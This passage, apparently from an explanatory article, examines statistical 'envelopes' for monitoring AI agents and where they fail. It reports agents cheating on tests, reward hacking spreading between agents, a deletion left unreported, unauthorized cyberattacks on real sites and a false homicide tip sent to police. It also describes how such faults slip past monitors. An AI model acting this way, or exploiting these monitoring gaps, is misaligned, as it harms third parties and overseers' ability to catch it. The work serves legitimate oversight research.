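At least 92% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would therefore lie inside a 95% envelope. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the bound is consistent with an envelope catching anywhere from none to all of the cheating. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test for cheating, so cheating rates in everyday work may differ.

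An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 has an average cheating rate of 8%. If the operator sets a separate threshold for each scenario, cheating becomes the norm in those two, and an honest run would trigger an alarm.

An operator can remove cheating runs before estimating the envelope, but only if a person or a monitor recognizes them. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases. If 62.8% of the runs in a log involved cheating and vetting removed 90% of those, 14% of the remaining runs would still involve cheating. A 95% envelope estimated from the remaining runs could catch at most 35% of cheating runs like the ones the vetting missed.

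### Ordinary actions in the wrong context

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to compile the same code twice. According to Faisal, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Normal runs of this task also delete large files, and this deletion was harmful only because someone still needed the file.

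An envelope can account for context if the log records it. Suppose 5% of the refund shop's runs concern orders already refunded, and most of its runs end in a refund. Both features are common, so separate limits on each would flag nothing. But if the agent normally refuses second refunds, the combination almost never occurs, and an envelope over both features can exclude it. If the log doesn't record earlier refunds, the envelope can't distinguish a second refund from a first.

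Sometimes even the agent lacks the context needed to recognize that its actions are harmful. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security exercises in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Attacks are normal in the logs of such exercises, and the same commands would have done no damage in a closed simulation.

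Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. If it did occur there, an envelope based on ordinary work would be much more likely to catch it than one based on security exercises.

### Harm spread over many runs

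Suppose a fault raises the score of every refund run by a tenth of a standard deviation, and scores follow a bell curve. With a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, each faulty run has a 1.3% chance of triggering an alarm. But if the runs are independent, the average score of a day's 2,000 runs rises by 4.5 of its own standard deviations. A test on that average with the same false-alarm rate would catch the fault on 98% of days.

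The daily average needs its own calibration sample of at least 99 normal days, because each day now counts as a single observation. The test also detects only faults that move the average. A fraudster who files 100 false claims of $38 a month through different customer accounts collects $3,800 and barely changes the average. To find these claims, the shop would have to group runs by something they share, such as the bank account that receives the money.

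Misbehavior can also spread among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Honest agents also cooperate by reading a teammate's work and submitting something similar, so copied cheats may look more normal than the original.

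Stopping the first cheat may be too late to keep other agents from cheating. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated when they could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected. The refund shop can block payments from a run that falls outside its envelope, but that doesn't undo what other agents have already read.

### Conditions missing from the logs

The same experiments show that an agent's past behavior may reveal little about how it will behave in new conditions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. An operator who had logged only solo runs would have had almost no cheating to study. The cause of the cheating may not even appear in the run where it happens. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again,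 compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

An update to the model can have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the new model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. An agent may also imitate normal behavior while pursuing a different goal.

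Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when past behavior determines what an agent will do after its environment changes. They assume the agent picks the decision with the best expected result according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. An observer also knows these effects but can't see the model.

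Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The developers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of earlier patients had. Two models of the world fit the earlier data perfectly but disagree about these new patients:

| | Success rate in the earlier data | Blood pressure fixed, first model | Blood pressure fixed, second model |
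|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model keeps choosing treatment B, while an agent with the second switches to A. No one can tell from the earlier data which model the agent has.

The observer can rule out A only if B would be better in the worst case. Let z be the fixed blood pressure. The data show how well each treatment works for patients who already had blood pressure z, but not how well it would work for the others once the drug had changed theirs. In the worst case for B, it fails for all of those other patients and A works for all of them. When the agent has no further information about the patient, the condition is therefore

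P(success and z, under B) > P(success and z, under A) + P(not z, under A)

In the example, this would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. The condition would hold if more than two-thirds of the earlier patients had been at z and the success rates at z were unchanged. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact, so whenever it fails for every alternative to a decision, the observer can't rule that decision out.

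Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if the agent learns that something has changed and not how, no amount of past data can rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent pursues a different goal from the one the observer measures and the relationship between the two is unknown.

Language-model agents may not choose so consistently, and without that assumption an observer could usually rule out even less. An envelope also uses less information than this observer has, because it is based on how often the agent did something and not on what each alternative would have achieved. However, it only has to detect unusual choices, not predict what the agent will choose. A switch from treatment B to treatment A would go undetected if many patients in the log had received A, but it could trigger an alarm if A had been rare.

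### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. They fall into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

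Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide had a police tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police said the tip was dated July 18 and had been flagged as spam, so they had not passed it on for investigation.

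The table below is an analysis of this published account, not a measurement. It assumes an envelope estimated from other runs of the same task.

| Feature | Unusual? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | probably not | opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it fits the task |
| Length of the message | probably not | a few sentences are normal for a contact form |
| Web address | uninformative | the pages were random, so most addresses would be new |
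| Topic of the page | probably | few random pages concern a homicide |
| Recipient of the form | probably | few random forms go to the police |
| Support for the claim | possibly | the message refers to a description that the page lacks |

An envelope over actions and message lengths would therefore probably have missed the tip. One that included the page's topic might have caught it, but would also have flagged a run that only summarized the same page. Combining the recipient with whether the agent submitted anything would separate the tip from the summary. Even then, the tip would have been one of many alarms, most of them probably false.

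The claim's truth is harder to turn into a feature. A language model could compare each message with the page and score how much of the message the page supports. But if the agent often invented details to complete example forms, unsupported claims would be normal too. The other three categories might be easier to detect. For instance, a link-shortening service would stand out in the agent's tool calls the first few times, but not after the agent had used it in thousands of logged runs.

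### Limits of learning from normal runs

Image-classification researchers study a similar problem, out-of-distribution detection, in which a method sees only normal examples and must later recognize abnormal ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when any method can learn to do this. The paper defines the problem as learnable if some method's average error approaches the lowest achievable error as the log grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration.

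Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable if the pairs of normal and abnormal distributions can be anything. Suppose normal and faulty refund runs are equally likely to land at certain points. The best rule accepts runs at those points if 1% of new runs are faulty, but rejects them if 90% are. The log of normal runs looks the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both. For neural networks and for thresholds on common scores, Fang and colleagues prove that a single overlapping pair among the possibilities makes the problem unlearnable when the share of abnormal runs is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, treat this share as known and note that some overlapping cases then become learnable.

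The problem can remain unlearnable even when normal and faulty durations don't overlap. Suppose normal runs take any time between 30 and 50 seconds, except for a tiny gap around 41.17 seconds, and faulty runs always take exactly 41.17 seconds. For a log of any size, the gap could be too narrow to notice. A method that accepts all durations between 30 and 50 seconds would miss every fault, but rejecting durations that fall in any small gap in the log would reject many normal runs if the gaps were due to chance.

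Fang and colleagues prove this kind of result for classifiers with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri remove that restriction and also let the method keep collecting runs until it judges that it has enough. The problem is still unlearnable in general, because every finite log is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. Further assumptions can make it learnable:

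| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal runs are more than a known distance τ apart | yes |
| The normal or the abnormal density has a known degree of smoothness | yes |
| The normal region is convex | no, with two or more features |
| The normal region is convex and normal runs have a density | yes, but no fixed number of runs is always enough |
| Only finitely many different runs are possible | yes, with a flexible enough classifier |

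In the first two rows, a fixed number of runs is enough if the size of the normal region also has a known limit. Fang and colleagues add a condition for cases where the normal distribution comes from a finite list. The problem is then learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution on the list, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on normal runs and on every abnormal distribution that might occur alongside that normal distribution.

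Garov and Chaudhuri's basic method accepts a run only if no abnormal distribution that fits the assumptions and the log could produce it. Assuming a minimum distance τ, the method accepts everything within τ of a logged run, which gives Devroye and Wise's union of balls. Assuming a convex normal region, it accepts the smallest convex region that contains the log. Both are familiar kinds of envelope, and each is the right answer if its assumption holds.

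The refund agent satisfies the last row of the table if the shop records only patterns of up to five tool calls, since 1,364 are possible. But a refund to a stranger follows the same pattern as an ordinary one, so normal and faulty runs overlap. If the shop also recorded recipients and text, it could remove the overlap, but the number of possible runs would be enormous. The shop would need some other assumption, such as a minimum distance between normal and faulty runs, which it can't check using normal runs alone.

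Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may still succeed because real data have helpful properties. The two views are compatible because the impossibility results concern the worst case. Neither view affects the conformal guarantee on false alarms.

### Faults that nobody listed

The best argument for an envelope is that it can catch faults nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's instructions for the web task banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the false tip got past the declared rules. An envelope that included the page's topic might have flagged it without a rule about police forms.

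Instructions that warn an agent against known ways of cheating may not prevent new ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks, partly to test whether prompts can also prevent exploits their writers didn't anticipate. An envelope doesn't need a list of exploits, but it can catch a new one only if the features reflect it and it isn't already common in the agent's behavior.

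Once a fault is known, the operator can label examples of it for training. Fang and colleagues note that detectors trained with some abnormal examples perform much better than those trained without any. The shop could keep its envelope and add a classifier trained on known faults, setting each to a false-alarm rate of 0.5% so that the combined rate stays within 1%.

This makes unlisted faults somewhat harder to detect. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, lowering the envelope's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts its detection power from 90% to 85%. But the classifier can catch known faults deep inside the envelope, as long as the representation distinguishes them from normal runs. For the build cache, labels would help little until the log also recorded who was using each file.
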